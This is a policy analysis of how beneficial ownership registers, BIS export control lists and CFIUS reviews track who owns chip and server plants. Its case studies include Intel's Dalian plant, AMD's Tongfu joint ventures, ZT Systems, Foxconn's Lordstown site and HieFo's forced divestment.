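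Governments created these registers to fight money laundering and tax evasion. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body that sets rules against money laundering and reviews how well countries follow them. Its Recommendation 24, which it strengthened in March 2022, requires countries to ensure that authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about who owns companies. A public body must hold this information, unless the country has another mechanism that works as quickly. The standard does not require countries to make the information public.

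FATF's rules set out steps for identifying a company's owner. The first is to look for anyone with a controlling ownership stake, for which a country may set a threshold no higher than 25 percent. If there is no such person, or there is doubt about them, the next step is to look for someone who controls the company by other means. If that fails too, the company names a senior manager. A register can therefore list someone who owns no part of the company. This is quite likely for companies that belong to a Chinese province or ministry, because no individual holds the shares.

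| Place | Who has to report | Who can look up an owner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Since March 2025, only foreign companies registered to do business there | Authorities and, with the company's consent, banks |
| European Union | Companies in every member state | Authorities, banks and people with a "legitimate interest" |
| United Kingdom | Most companies | Anyone, free of charge |
| Singapore | Most companies | Authorities |
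| Hong Kong | Most companies, which keep the register themselves | Law enforcement officers |
| Mainland China | Most companies | Authorities and, for checking customers, banks |

The United States began collecting beneficial ownership reports late and then largely stopped. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and companies began reporting in January 2024. Officials expected more than 32 million companies to report anyone who owned at least 25 percent or exercised substantial control. In March 2025, after a year of lawsuits, the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving well under 1 percent of the expected companies to report. The rule also excused the remaining foreign companies from naming American owners.

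The narrowing freed companies like Aivres and RiCloud AI from any duty to report, but it may have made little difference to hardware manufacturers. The act targeted shell companies and had always exempted operating companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in American sales and a physical office there.

A 2018 EU directive opened member states' beneficial ownership registers to everyone. On 22 November 2022, in a case brought against Luxembourg's register, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this general public access, ruling that it interfered too seriously with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public almost at once.

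A 2024 EU directive replaced public access to beneficial ownership registers with access for people who can show a legitimate interest, and gave member states until 10 July 2026 to write this into national law. Journalists and campaign groups that work on money laundering qualify. So does someone about to do business with a company who wants to avoid a link to money laundering or related crimes. An exporter in Taiwan might want to know whether a Dutch customer's owner lives in Shanghai in order to comply with American chip rules, but it does not fit that description very well.

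The British register, which dates from 2016, is the easiest to use. Anyone can search it online for people who hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, or who have other significant control. For years the registry, Companies House, published what companies sent in with almost no checking. Since 18 November 2025 new directors and owners have had to prove their identity, and the government gave existing ones a year to do the same.

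Singapore has had a central register of controllers since 2020, but only the authorities can use it. The public can buy a record of a company's directors and shareholders, which is how journalists learned of Swiftdata. Since 2025 companies have also had to tell the registry when a director or shareholder is a nominee, someone who acts on another person's behalf. The public can see who is a nominee but not whom they act for.

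Hong Kong has no central register of this kind. Since 2018 each company has kept its own list of significant controllers, which law enforcement officers can ask to inspect. NVIDIA or a bank in Jakarta has no right to inspect the list and would have to rely on what the customer chose to share.

### How accurate the registers are

Researchers have found it easier to test whether anyone checks ownership information than whether it is true. The best experiment, *Global Shell Games* (2012), predates most of the registers. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants seeking to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that form companies, in over 180 countries. FATF's standards already expected such firms to identify their customers. In 48 percent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents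 at all. Firms in tax havens did better than those in rich countries such as the United States, so a place's reputation for secrecy is a poor guide to how carefully its firms check.

The campaign group Global Witness analysed the British register in 2018, when it covered about four million companies. It found more than 4,000 owners listed as under the age of two, including one with a birth date in the future. Five people together appeared to control more than 6,000 companies. Most of the infants are presumably typing errors, and 4,000 errors would affect only about one company in a thousand. But the study showed that nobody had been checking the entries, since any program could have rejected a future birth date.

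A false but plausible entry is a much bigger problem, and these methods can't detect it. If Swiftdata's entry in Singapore named a nominee's cousin as the controller, nothing in the data would look wrong. To measure that kind of error, researchers would need a set of companies whose real owners were already known from leaked documents or court cases. Those companies aren't typical, because someone has usually been trying to hide something.

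FATF's reviews are broader. Its assessors visit a country and judge both its laws and whether they work. In 2022 FATF reported that 52 percent of the countries assessed had the laws needed to find out who owns companies, but only 9 percent were applying them effectively. These figures reflect expert judgement rather than a count of errors, and countries have changed many laws since. Even if the share of effective countries had tripled, an exporter could not count on a randomly chosen customer being covered by a dependable register.

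### What registers lack for export control

Even if a register is perfectly accurate, its 25 percent threshold is one problem for exporters. If four people in Shanghai each own 24 percent of a company, none of them has to appear as an owner unless they are acting together, even though they own 96 percent between them. The Affiliates Rule would count all four stakes if the owners were on the Entity List.

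Chains of companies make it easier for owners to stay below the reporting threshold. EU rules that apply from July 2027 multiply the percentages in a chain, unlike the Affiliates Rule. Under the EU method, someone with 40 percent of a company that owns half of a chip plant has a 20 percent share, which is below the threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, and the EU rules allow one of 15 percent in high-risk sectors. But more people would then have to report, and registries would have more entries to check.

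Beneficial ownership registers also identify the people who ultimately own or control a company, whereas a seller applying the headquarters test needs to know the top company and where its head office is. Many registers record the owner's country of residence, which might help with the checks under the November rule. For the headquarters test, the seller would often learn more from ordinary group accounts, if the group publishes any.

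FATF suggests a month as a reasonable period for updating a register entry after a change, and a seller who ships before the update will see the old owner. Old entries also matter because whether a past sale broke the rules depends on who the parent was on the day of shipment. The British register keeps its old entries online. In Hong Kong, a company has to keep a former controller's details for only six years, and in the EU, the right to see past owners is mostly limited to journalists and campaigners.

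No beneficial ownership register lists a company's factories. When the fictional Ostrell Packaging sold its Braga plant to a Portuguese company, Ostrell's entry would not have changed. The buyer's entry would have named the former plant manager as the company's owner, but would not have shown that it now had a chip-testing line once run by a publicly traded firm.

Britain comes closest to linking owners to places. Since 2022, foreign companies that own land in the United Kingdom have had to register their beneficial owners. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Arun Advani, Cesar Poux, Anna Powell-Smith and Andy Summers matched this register against official records of land ownership. They found that essential information about the owners was missing or closed to the public for about 109,000 of 152,000 properties, or 71 percent. Most of the gaps came from how Parliament designed the scheme, particularly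 its treatment of trusts, rather than from owners breaking the law.

Even a complete land register would identify only the landlord, and companies often rent the buildings they work in. Megaspeed was a tenant of Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the Boston investment firm Bain Capital, so a search for the building's owner would have led to Bain. Bridge has since removed Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*.

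## Factories that change hands inside a larger acquisition

Takeover announcements usually give the price and the main products but rarely list the factories, so a buyer can acquire plants in countries that the announcement never mentions. When Wingtech, a Chinese phone assembler, bought Nexperia, it also acquired a packaging plant in Dongguan. Nexperia then bought Newport Wafer Fab in Wales, so Wingtech for a time owned a British chip factory.

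### Why the old name stays

A share purchase doesn't change a subsidiary's legal identity, so its environmental permits, customs registration and supply contracts normally stay valid. Nothing therefore prompts an official to enter a new name. The new owner may also prefer to keep the old name, because chip customers approve individual plants before accepting parts from them, and a renaming can mean new paperwork with every customer.

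Subsidies often stay with the company that signed for them, even after it sells the plant. General Motors closed its car factory in Lordstown, Ohio, in 2019 and sold it to a start-up, Lordstown Motors. In 2020 the state ordered General Motors to repay $28 million in tax credits. A list of subsidies would therefore link the site to a company that no longer owned it.

Entries in factory databases go out of date because people compile them from news reports when plants open and have no reason to check them again until a user complains.

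An outdated name weakens an export control only if someone relies on it and would have decided differently with the correct name. Knowing who could have learned of the change, when, and from which document helps determine whether that happened.

### Intel's memory plant in Dalian

Intel built a factory in the Chinese port of Dalian that makes NAND flash, memory that keeps its data when the power is off and that data centres use in solid-state drives. On 19 October 2020 Intel and the South Korean memory maker SK hynix announced that SK hynix would buy the plant and the rest of Intel's NAND business for $9 billion, in two steps more than three years apart.

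*SK Hynix completes first phase of Intel NAND business acquisition* (Jang, 2021) reports that SK hynix paid $7 billion at the first closing, on 29 December 2021, after Chinese authorities approved the deal earlier that month. SK hynix received the building, some of the equipment and the solid-state drive business, and put the drive business into a new American subsidiary, Solidigm. Intel kept the plant's workforce and the technology for making the wafers, and continued manufacturing there under contract. SK hynix acquired the rest at the second closing, on 27 March 2025. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to American investors, puts that payment at about $1.9 billion after adjustments and records the end of the manufacturing contract.

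| Period | Who owned the plant | Who employed the staff and made the wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Until 29 December 2021 | Intel | Intel |
| 29 December 2021 to 27 March 2025 | SK hynix | Intel |
| From 27 March 2025 | SK hynix | SK hynix |

For three years and three months, the question of whose plant it was had two defensible answers, and anyone who read the 2020 announcement could have given both.

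The American government's list of validated end-users showed only Intel. BIS created the validated end-user programme in 2007 so that suppliers could ship to trusted factories without applying for a licence each time. The list gives each company's name, the sites that may receive goods and the kinds of goods allowed. The committee that runs the Entity List also decides who is on this list. The status became very valuable to the Korean-owned factories in China after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to the country.

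On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it was removing three companies from its list of validated end users. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) names them as Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) Ltd, Samsung China Semiconductor and SK hynix Semiconductor (China). Intel had sold the Dalian building more than three and a half years earlier, and had sold the last of the business five months earlier.

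Some readers assumed from the name that Intel still owned the Dalian plant. MLex's *US Commerce removes certain export privileges for Intel, Samsung* (2025) described the affected companies as subsidiaries of Intel and Samsung, and China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, also used the Intel name when it objected to the decision. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities* (2025) correctly identified Dalian as an SK hynix plant. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's alert on the revocation did too, but it dated the purchase to 2025, when only the second step took place.

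BIS may not have made a mistake in using the old name. Chen's *Intel's Dalian plant officially renamed SK Hynix amid US export controls tightening* reported the change of name in September 2025, just after the revocation. If the company was still registered as Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) in August, the notice was accurate about the legal entity but misleading about the owner. Officials very probably knew who owned the plant, since the sale was public and they were revoking the status of foreign-owned factories in general. The old name confused journalists and perhaps some suppliers, but there is no sign that it led BIS to allow a shipment it would otherwise have stopped.

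### What replaced the authorisations

The revocation took effect on 31 December 2025. BIS expected it to add 1,000 licence applications a year, but then settled on annual licences, each covering a year's worth of equipment. Kwon (2026) reports on the Korean site iNews24 that BIS issued Dalian's 2026 licence in December 2025 and set limits on quantities. Nam (2026) writes in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the annual licences allow certain equipment but none for upgrading the technology or adding capacity.

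SK hynix and BIS disagree about what counts as adding capacity. A second building at Dalian, called Mod B, went up in 2023, but a slump in the memory market left it only partly equipped. SK hynix argues that putting machines into an existing, empty cleanroom is not an expansion. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told the company in late October 2026 that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand factories, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). SK hynix told Reuters that it was not pursuing more capacity, but people familiar with the talks said that higher output at Dalian was meant to help pay for new American factories.

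Solidigm had planned to build two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that it had dropped the plan by 4 December. A weaker NAND market was part of the reason. BIS had still not granted the additional Dalian licences that day, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). The two sides were negotiating the 2027 licence separately.

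The change also made the owner's name less important. Validated status depended on trust in a particular company at a particular site, so a sale could weaken the reason for granting it. An annual licence with quantity limits restricts which machines may enter the building, whoever owns it.

### AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and Penang

AMD once packaged and tested many of its own processors in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia. On 15 October 2015 it announced that it would sell 85 percent of both operations to Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, a Chinese packaging company, for about $371 million. The sale closed on 29 April 2016, and AMD kept 15 percent.

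The names in this deal were misleading. The Japanese group Fujitsu owned only a minority stake in Nantong Fujitsu, which soon changed its English name to Tongfu Microelectronics. The plants became Suzhou TF-AMD Semiconductor and TF AMD Microelectronics (Penang), so they still carry AMD's name more than ten years after AMD sold control. China's national chip investment fund helped finance the purchase and later exchanged its interest for shares in Tongfu.

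Investors could follow all this in AMD's annual reports, which describe the two joint ventures and their ownership. Tongfu, which trades on the Shenzhen exchange, reports on the same plants to Chinese shareholders. The marking on an AMD processor's lid may show buyers that it was made in Malaysia, but not that a Chinese company runs the factory.

The plants still do much the same work. They assemble and test AMD's processors for personal computers and servers, as well as its graphics chips, and AMD buys more than $1 billion of services from them a year. Tongfu says it handles over 80 percent of AMD's packaging and testing orders. It has also told investors that it had some work on the MI300, an AMD chip for AI data centres, though TSMC does the most demanding part of that packaging. AMD's accounts say its 15 percent stake gives it "significant influence", which is plausible because its orders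 keep both factories busy, but Tongfu's 85 percent clearly makes it the parent company.

Nobody concealed the sale of the Penang plant, but its Chinese ultimate parent matters more now than it did in 2016 because BIS introduced its headquarters test in 2023. Under that test, AMD would need a licence to send the plant an unfinished chip that already exceeded the performance limits, unless an exception applied. Since 19 November 2026, Malaysia has also been one of the five countries where advanced chips need a licence by destination, and AMD's minority stake doesn't give the plant an American parent. Ordinary processors are unaffected because they fall below the limits.

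### How the foundry rule treats packaging plants

A packaging plant can also make a larger processor by joining several dies, the small pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, in one package. Modern processors are often made this way. Four dies with 20 billion transistors each make a processor with 80 billion, as many as NVIDIA's H100. A foundry that made only the dies might think it was making four modest chips.

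BIS addressed this in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025. BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of parts with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance limits, and that a customer could order a die just under the transistor threshold and have a contractor package it into a more powerful chip. Foundries often couldn't check because their contracts barred them from examining customers' design files.

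The rule therefore presumes that any logic chip made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip if a foundry or packaging contractor exports it, so shipping it anywhere in the world needs a licence. The exporter can overcome this presumption in three ways.

| Way out | What the exporter relies on | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised chip designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit | The designer's status | Still open |
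| The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, and verifies the transistor count | Where the packaging takes place | Closed for designers from certain countries |
| An approved packaging contractor packages the chip and verifies the transistor count | Which contractor does the work | Closed for designers from certain countries |

The finished package normally has to contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS chose measures that companies can check without seeing the design. The foundry knows which process it used, and the packager can tell it how many dies went into the package.

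ETNews, a South Korean trade newspaper, counted 24 approved packaging contractors in November 2026, six of them Korean, including Samsung and Nepes. To join the list, a company must disclose its ownership and agree to on-site BIS inspections, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. So BIS asks who owns a packaging plant only once, when the company applies, and foundries rely on the list after that.

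AMD is also on the published list of approved designers, so its own statement about a chip's design is enough. Tongfu's ownership of the Suzhou and Penang plants therefore does not affect the presumption for AMD's chips. A small, unknown designer that used the Suzhou plant would not have this help, because Suzhou is in an embargoed country.

Authorised designers are not on any list, so the foundry has to check for itself that a designer qualifies. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that are mostly American allies, must have no ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, and must give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS. If a Shenzhen company bought a Taiwanese designer, the designer would lose its authorised status at once, but the foundry would have to notice the purchase.

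BIS planned to tighten this status in April 2026 by requiring designers to apply for full approval, but *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December. After that date, a designer that has applied keeps its authorised status for only 180 days from its application, so one that applies on 31 December has until 29 June 2027.

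The November 2026 rule closed the routes through packaging plants to designers that are based in China, Russia or another country in the American groups of concern, or whose ultimate parent is. It also closed them to designers in Malaysia and the other four countries where the rule requires a licence for advanced chips. According to ETNews, the aim is to prevent Chinese money from being used to set up front companies in Southeast Asia, which would order chips just under the transistor limit from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. BIS says more generally that it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use chip factories elsewhere.

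A start-up with its head office in Kuala Lumpur is not eligible for authorised status either, so it now needs BIS's full approval to avoid the presumption, even if its chip has nothing to do with AI and a trusted Korean contractor packages it. ETNews reports that smaller designers had been the main users of the packaging routes and that the Korean industry fears losing their orders. The change closes a gap that front companies could exploit, because a transistor count doesn't show who will use the chip. But it also makes a verified transistor count irrelevant for every designer in the five countries.

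### ZT Systems and three owners in a year

A company can also acquire a factory that it plans to resell. ZT Systems, of New Jersey, designed and built servers for large cloud companies. On 19 August 2024, AMD announced that it would buy ZT for $4.9 billion, including up to $400 million that depended on later results. AMD wanted ZT's engineers, who knew how to design whole racks of AI servers. It said in the same announcement that it would look for a buyer for the factories, because server makers such as Dell are AMD's customers and would not want it as a competitor.

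AMD completed its purchase of ZT Systems on 31 March 2025. On 19 May it agreed to sell the manufacturing business, which included plants in New Jersey and Texas, to Sanmina, a Californian contract manufacturer, for up to $3 billion, of which $450 million depended on the business's performance. The sale closed on 27 October, after AMD had owned the factories for 210 days. A database that recorded owners every 31 December would omit AMD, listing ZT's founder as the owner in 2024 and Sanmina in 2025.

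In this case the acquisition made the plants easier to trace. ZT had been private and had to publish little, while AMD and Sanmina file reports with the SEC that show the agreements, prices and closing dates. AMD's 2025 accounts listed the factories as a business held for sale, so readers could see that AMD did not plan to keep them.

Anyone who saw only the first news, that AMD had bought ZT Systems, would still attribute the factories to the wrong company today, which matters when estimating AMD's manufacturing capacity. The error made little difference to American export controls, because every owner was American and the main plants were in the United States.

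### Crescent Dune in Ohio

Foxconn bought the former General Motors factory in Lordstown from Lordstown Motors for $230 million in May 2022, intending to make electric vehicles there. On 4 August 2025, Foxconn told the Taiwan Stock Exchange that its subsidiaries were selling the site and its machinery to Crescent Dune LLC for $375 million.

Anyone can form an LLC, an American limited liability company, for a single purchase. The filing met Foxconn's duty to tell shareholders about a large sale, but outsiders could not identify the buyer from its name. Foxconn described the buyer only as an existing business partner.

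Shareholders and the public knew about the plant's sale for four days before they learned who the buyer was. On 8 August Bloomberg reported that it was SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which wanted the site for Stargate, its data centre project with OpenAI and Oracle. On 18 August Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said that Foxconn and SoftBank would make data centre equipment there together.

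Companies often buy property under names that don't identify them, to keep the price down or to avoid announcing a project early. In this case the delay in identifying the buyer was short, and there is little sign that it led to a worse export control decision. The factory was in the United States, the seller was Taiwanese and the reported buyer was Japanese. But the discovery depended on a journalist with good sources, and without that reporting the same filing would have kept the buyer hidden.

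### Late disclosure and harm to a control

| Plant | When ownership changed | First public document about the change | When the buyer's identity became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalian | 29 December 2021, completed 27 March 2025 | Intel and SK hynix's announcement, 19 October 2020 | The same day |
| Suzhou and Penang | 29 April 2016 | AMD and Nantong Fujitsu's announcement, 15 October 2015 | The same day |
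| ZT Systems' factories | 31 March and 27 October 2025 | AMD's announcements, 19 August 2024 and 19 May 2025 | The same days |
| Lordstown | Sale disclosed 4 August 2025 | Foxconn's stock exchange filing | 8 August 2025, through Bloomberg |

Only the Ohio buyer's identity came out late. At the other plants, the buyer was public months before the sale closed, and the trouble came from records that nobody updated. Every deal involved at least one publicly traded company, so these cases are probably more transparent than most. A sale between two private firms in a country without an open company register might leave no public document.

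An outdated name on the Entity List can make an exporter miss a restriction, while one on a list that grants permission can let exports continue to a factory that has changed owners. The validated end-user list still named Intel in 2025, so a supplier that checked it got a match and could ship to Dalian, even though Intel, the company BIS appeared to have trusted, had sold the plant. This did no visible harm because BIS also trusted the buyer, SK hynix, which had its own entry for another factory. If a Chinese group had bought the plant, American tools might have kept arriving under Intel's name until the committee removed the entry.

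The list of approved packaging contractors has the same weakness. Suppose Ostrell Packaging, the fictional Portuguese company, were on it instead of the Entity List, and the Shenzhen group bought its parent in Helsinki. A Taiwanese foundry that looked up Ostrell the next day would find the same name and the same plant in Porto. The foundry could keep relying on Ostrell's transistor counts, even though the ownership details in Ostrell's application to BIS would be out of date.

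## CFIUS and other government reviews of acquisitions

Control lists go out of date when a factory changes hands because nobody has to recheck them at that moment. Acquisition reviews, however, begin with the sale. Officials look at who is buying and can block the deal, attach conditions to it or undo it afterwards. In the United States, CFIUS conducts these reviews. The Treasury chairs it, and its other members include the Department of Defense and the Department of Commerce, which runs the Entity List.

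### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review a deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Under *§ 800.252*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a US business is any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whoever controls it, so a foreign company's American branch counts as one.

CFIUS's definition of "foreign person" includes anyone who isn't an American national, even a permanent resident, and any company that such a person controls. A Delaware company run by a Chinese citizen can therefore be a foreign person for CFIUS, though not under the export regulations. If Aivres bought a server plant in Texas, CFIUS could probably review the purchase.

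The regulations include worked examples, which CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301* reproduces. Several of them concern factories and other premises.

| Deal | Can CFIUS review it as a change of control? |
|---|---|
| A foreign company buys an empty American warehouse | No, though separate rules on land may apply |
| It buys the warehouse with the staff, customer list and equipment | Yes |
| It buys a manufacturer's assets, staff and know-how a week after production stopped | Yes |
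| It builds a new plant in the United States | No |
| One foreign company sells a US business to another | Yes |
| An American company sells a branch that is entirely abroad | No |
| A foreign company buys a piece of software and nothing else | No |

A building counts as a business when people, customers and know-how come with it. Foxconn's sale of its Ohio site and machinery to SoftBank's purchasing company falls somewhere between the two warehouse examples. Whether the sale included a business would depend on what else went with the machines.

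CFIUS cannot review a foreign group's creation of an American company from scratch. If Inspur founded its Californian business itself, CFIUS could not have examined either the founding or the later renaming to Aivres.

Since 2020 CFIUS has also been able to review some investments that do not give the investor control, in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review certain purchases of land near ports and military sites as well.

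### How the rules define control

CFIUS's definition of control sets no minimum shareholding. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online eCFR, defines control as the power to decide important matters for a company, "whether or not exercised". The power can come from shares, board seats, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together. Important matters include closing or moving a factory, ending major contracts and appointing senior managers.

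In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company gains control of an American firm by buying 7 percent of its voting shares along with the right to terminate its significant contracts. A 9 percent stake with a veto over dismissing senior executives also gives control, but a 13 percent stake with one of seven board seats and only ordinary protections for small shareholders does not.

A foreign buyer's promise not to use its control does little to prevent a CFIUS review. If a foreign company buys half the votes in an American firm where decisions need a majority, CFIUS can review the purchase even if the buyer agrees not to vote for ten years. Ostrell's Mexican partner owns only 30 percent of the Monterrey company but appoints its manager, so CFIUS would treat it as controlling the company if the plant were in Texas.

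Like the CHIPS Act's broad test, this open-ended definition is workable because it applies to few cases. CFIUS staff review a few hundred deals a year and can ask for the shareholders' agreements.

### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary, and the buyer and seller submit them together. Filing is mandatory in two main situations, both involving what the rules call critical technology or other sensitive businesses.

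A foreign buyer of control, or of certain lesser rights, in an American company that makes or develops critical technology generally has to file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) if the United States would require a licence to export that technology to the buyer or to anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the buyer's votes. The parties therefore have to trace the buyer's ownership chain before they can tell whether they need to file.

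A buyer must also file if it takes a "substantial interest" in a sensitive American business and a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the thresholds at 25 percent of the votes for the buyer's stake in the business and 49 percent for the government's stake in the buyer.

The parties must file with CFIUS at least 30 days before closing. The penalty for failing to do so can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. CFIUS formally found two violations of this requirement in 2025.

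Parties to other deals have to weigh the trouble of filing against the risk that CFIUS finds the deal later. The committee's power to call in a transaction never expires (HSF Kramer, 2026).

### The review and its outcomes

The parties can file either a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a notice, open a review itself or tell the parties that it can't reach a conclusion from what they submitted.

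A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, and CFIUS can follow this with an investigation of up to 45 more. In extraordinary circumstances it can add another 15 days. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide. These limits add up to 120 days, but the parties can withdraw their notice and file it again, which starts a new review. They withdrew and refiled about a quarter of the 2025 notices, mostly to gain time to consider the conditions that CFIUS wanted.

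Most reviews end with clearance, sometimes with conditions, which officials call mitigation. Clearance gives the deal a "safe harbor", meaning that CFIUS and the president won't reopen it unless the parties misled the committee or seriously broke the conditions. If CFIUS finds a risk that no conditions would fix, the parties usually give up the deal. Only the president can prohibit a deal or order a buyer to sell what it has already bought.

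CFIUS's annual report for 2025, published in August 2026, gives the latest figures.

| Step | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Declarations assessed | 140, of which 51 were mandatory |
| Notices reviewed | 207 |
| Notices that went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61, of which the parties refiled 51 |
| Notices on which CFIUS adopted measures or conditions | 25 |
| Notices that led to a presidential order to sell | 2 |
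| Older agreements and conditions still monitored at year-end | 234, together with the new ones |

The declarations and notices add up to 347, compared with 325 in 2024, according to the National Law Review (2025). The total overstates the number of deals because a refiled deal counts twice. CFIUS cleared 15 notices, about 7 percent, after reaching an agreement on conditions. A&O Shearman describes 12 percent of notices as needing conditions for clearance, but that share includes deals that the parties abandoned.

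Chinese buyers, including those from Hong Kong, filed 33 notices with CFIUS in 2025, the most from any country. But they accounted for only 8 of the 166 cases involving critical technology companies, compared with 20 for Japanese buyers. Chinese companies presumably expect CFIUS to oppose a bid for an American chip maker, so few of them make one.

### Finding deals that nobody filed

CFIUS also looks for transactions that the parties didn't report. Its staff use tips, news reports, commercial databases, classified reporting and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases and investigated 90. They opened official inquiries into 62 of these and asked for a filing in nine.

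Nine requests may be what a careful search should produce if almost all unreported deals are harmless, or a staff that can look closely at only 90 deals out of thousands may be missing some that matter. The published figures don't show which is true, because nobody outside the government can examine the deals that CFIUS set aside. Clifford Chance (2026) suggests that the long government shutdown in late 2025 partly explains a fall in inquiries that year.

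### Emcore's chip plant and HieFo

On 30 April 2024 Emcore, a New Jersey company that made navigation equipment for aircraft and weapons, sold its indium phosphide chip business, including a wafer plant in Alhambra, California. Indium phosphide is used to make lasers, and the plant's chips go into optical transceivers for data centres. The price was $2.92 million, and the buyer also took on some liabilities (EMCORE, 2024).

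The buyer, HieFo Corporation, was a new Delaware company. According to GDN Online, its founders were two former Emcore employees, an engineering vice-president and a sales director. HieFo kept the Alhambra plant running and said it had hired nearly all the key scientists, engineers and operating staff. The case closely resembles the fictional sale of the Braga plant to its former manager.

HieFo filed with CFIUS only after the purchase, once the committee's team that looks for unreported deals had investigated it, according to the US Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*. The Treasury did not accuse HieFo in that statement of breaking a duty to file.

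On 2 January 2026, twenty months after the sale, President Trump ordered HieFo to give up everything it had bought. The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* cites credible evidence that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo and that the company might act against national security. The Treasury warned that HieFo might gain access to Emcore's intellectual property and expertise, or divert the supply of indium phosphide chips away from the United States.

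None of the export control tests would have flagged HieFo at the time, because it was an American company with an American address, no listed owner and no reported parent company in China. CFIUS could act because it traces control up to an individual and considers that person's citizenship.

The supply risk is easier to understand than the expertise risk. The founders had worked at Emcore, so they already had much of its expertise and could have started a rival without buying anything. Owning the plant, however, let them choose its customers.

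The order gave HieFo 180 days, until 1 July 2026, to sell. HieFo had to name any buyer to CFIUS, which had 30 days to object and could consider whether the buyer had close ties to HieFo. Until the sale, HieFo had to certify every week that it was complying. It also had to hand over or destroy its copies of the intellectual property. Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) notes that the order was another case of the administration blocking an acquisition retroactively.

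HieFo found a buyer within two months. On 3 March, Semtech (2026), a Californian chip company, announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash and that CFIUS had not objected. Semtech plans to hire more staff at Alhambra and expand production. It bought HieFo Corporation itself, so the plant stayed with the same legal entity under a new owner.

Semtech's price was almost twelve times what HieFo had paid Emcore. Demand for data centre lasers had grown enormously in between. HieFo had also taken on liabilities and kept developing the products, so the difference isn't all profit. Still, the sale shows that being forced to sell doesn't have to ruin the seller. The government let the buyer and seller set the price.

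The order also caused confusion over Emcore's name. Velocity One had bought Emcore in February 2025 and turned it into EMCORE LLC. After the headlines in January 2026, the company posted *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines* (2026) to explain that the previous management had made the sale and that EMCORE LLC was not a party to the case. According to the notice, CFIUS's unresolved concerns were about who owned and controlled HieFo.

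### Magnachip's American connection

Magnachip, a chip maker, had its effective headquarters and all its factories in South Korea, but it was a Delaware corporation listed on the New York Stock Exchange. In March 2021 the Chinese private equity firm Wise Road Capital agreed to buy it for $1.4 billion.

Wise Road and Magnachip did not initially file with CFIUS. Magnachip said it believed it needed no US regulatory approval, and later explained that it had no employees, tangible assets or IT systems in the United States, according to Linklaters' *Thoughts on CFIUS's Review of Wise Road-Magnachip*. CFIUS contacted the companies in May and they filed a notice in June, according to Paul Hastings. On 15 June, CFIUS barred them from closing the deal while it investigated.

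Magnachip told investors in August that CFIUS had found national security risks in its planned sale to Wise Road and had identified no conditions that would adequately reduce them. Winston & Strawn's *CFIUS Blocks Magnachip Semiconductor Deal* (2021) quotes that filing and notes that the companies withdrew and refiled their notice in September. They abandoned the deal in December. Wise Road owed Magnachip a termination fee of $70.2 million, and Caixin's *Wise Road Drops $1.4 Billion Buyout of Magnachip* (2021) reports that it would pay $51 million of that promptly.

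CFIUS never explained publicly which US business it was reviewing. Cleary Gottlieb (2021) presumes the parties had thought CFIUS lacked jurisdiction because the company had so few links to the United States. The obvious links are its Delaware incorporation and New York listing, although the definition of a US business depends on commerce, not legal form. Because the parties complied, no court had to decide whether CFIUS was right. Clifford Chance's *Back to the Future* (2022) concludes that buyers should not underestimate CFIUS's jurisdiction.

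Wise Road planned to buy Magnachip through two companies, South Dearborn Limited in the Cayman Islands and Michigan Merger Sub in Delaware, according to Magnachip (2021). Neither name suggests a Chinese owner, but this did not affect the outcome because the parties had announced the deal and Wise Road's part in it. BIS put Wise Road on the Entity List three years later, alongside Wingtech.

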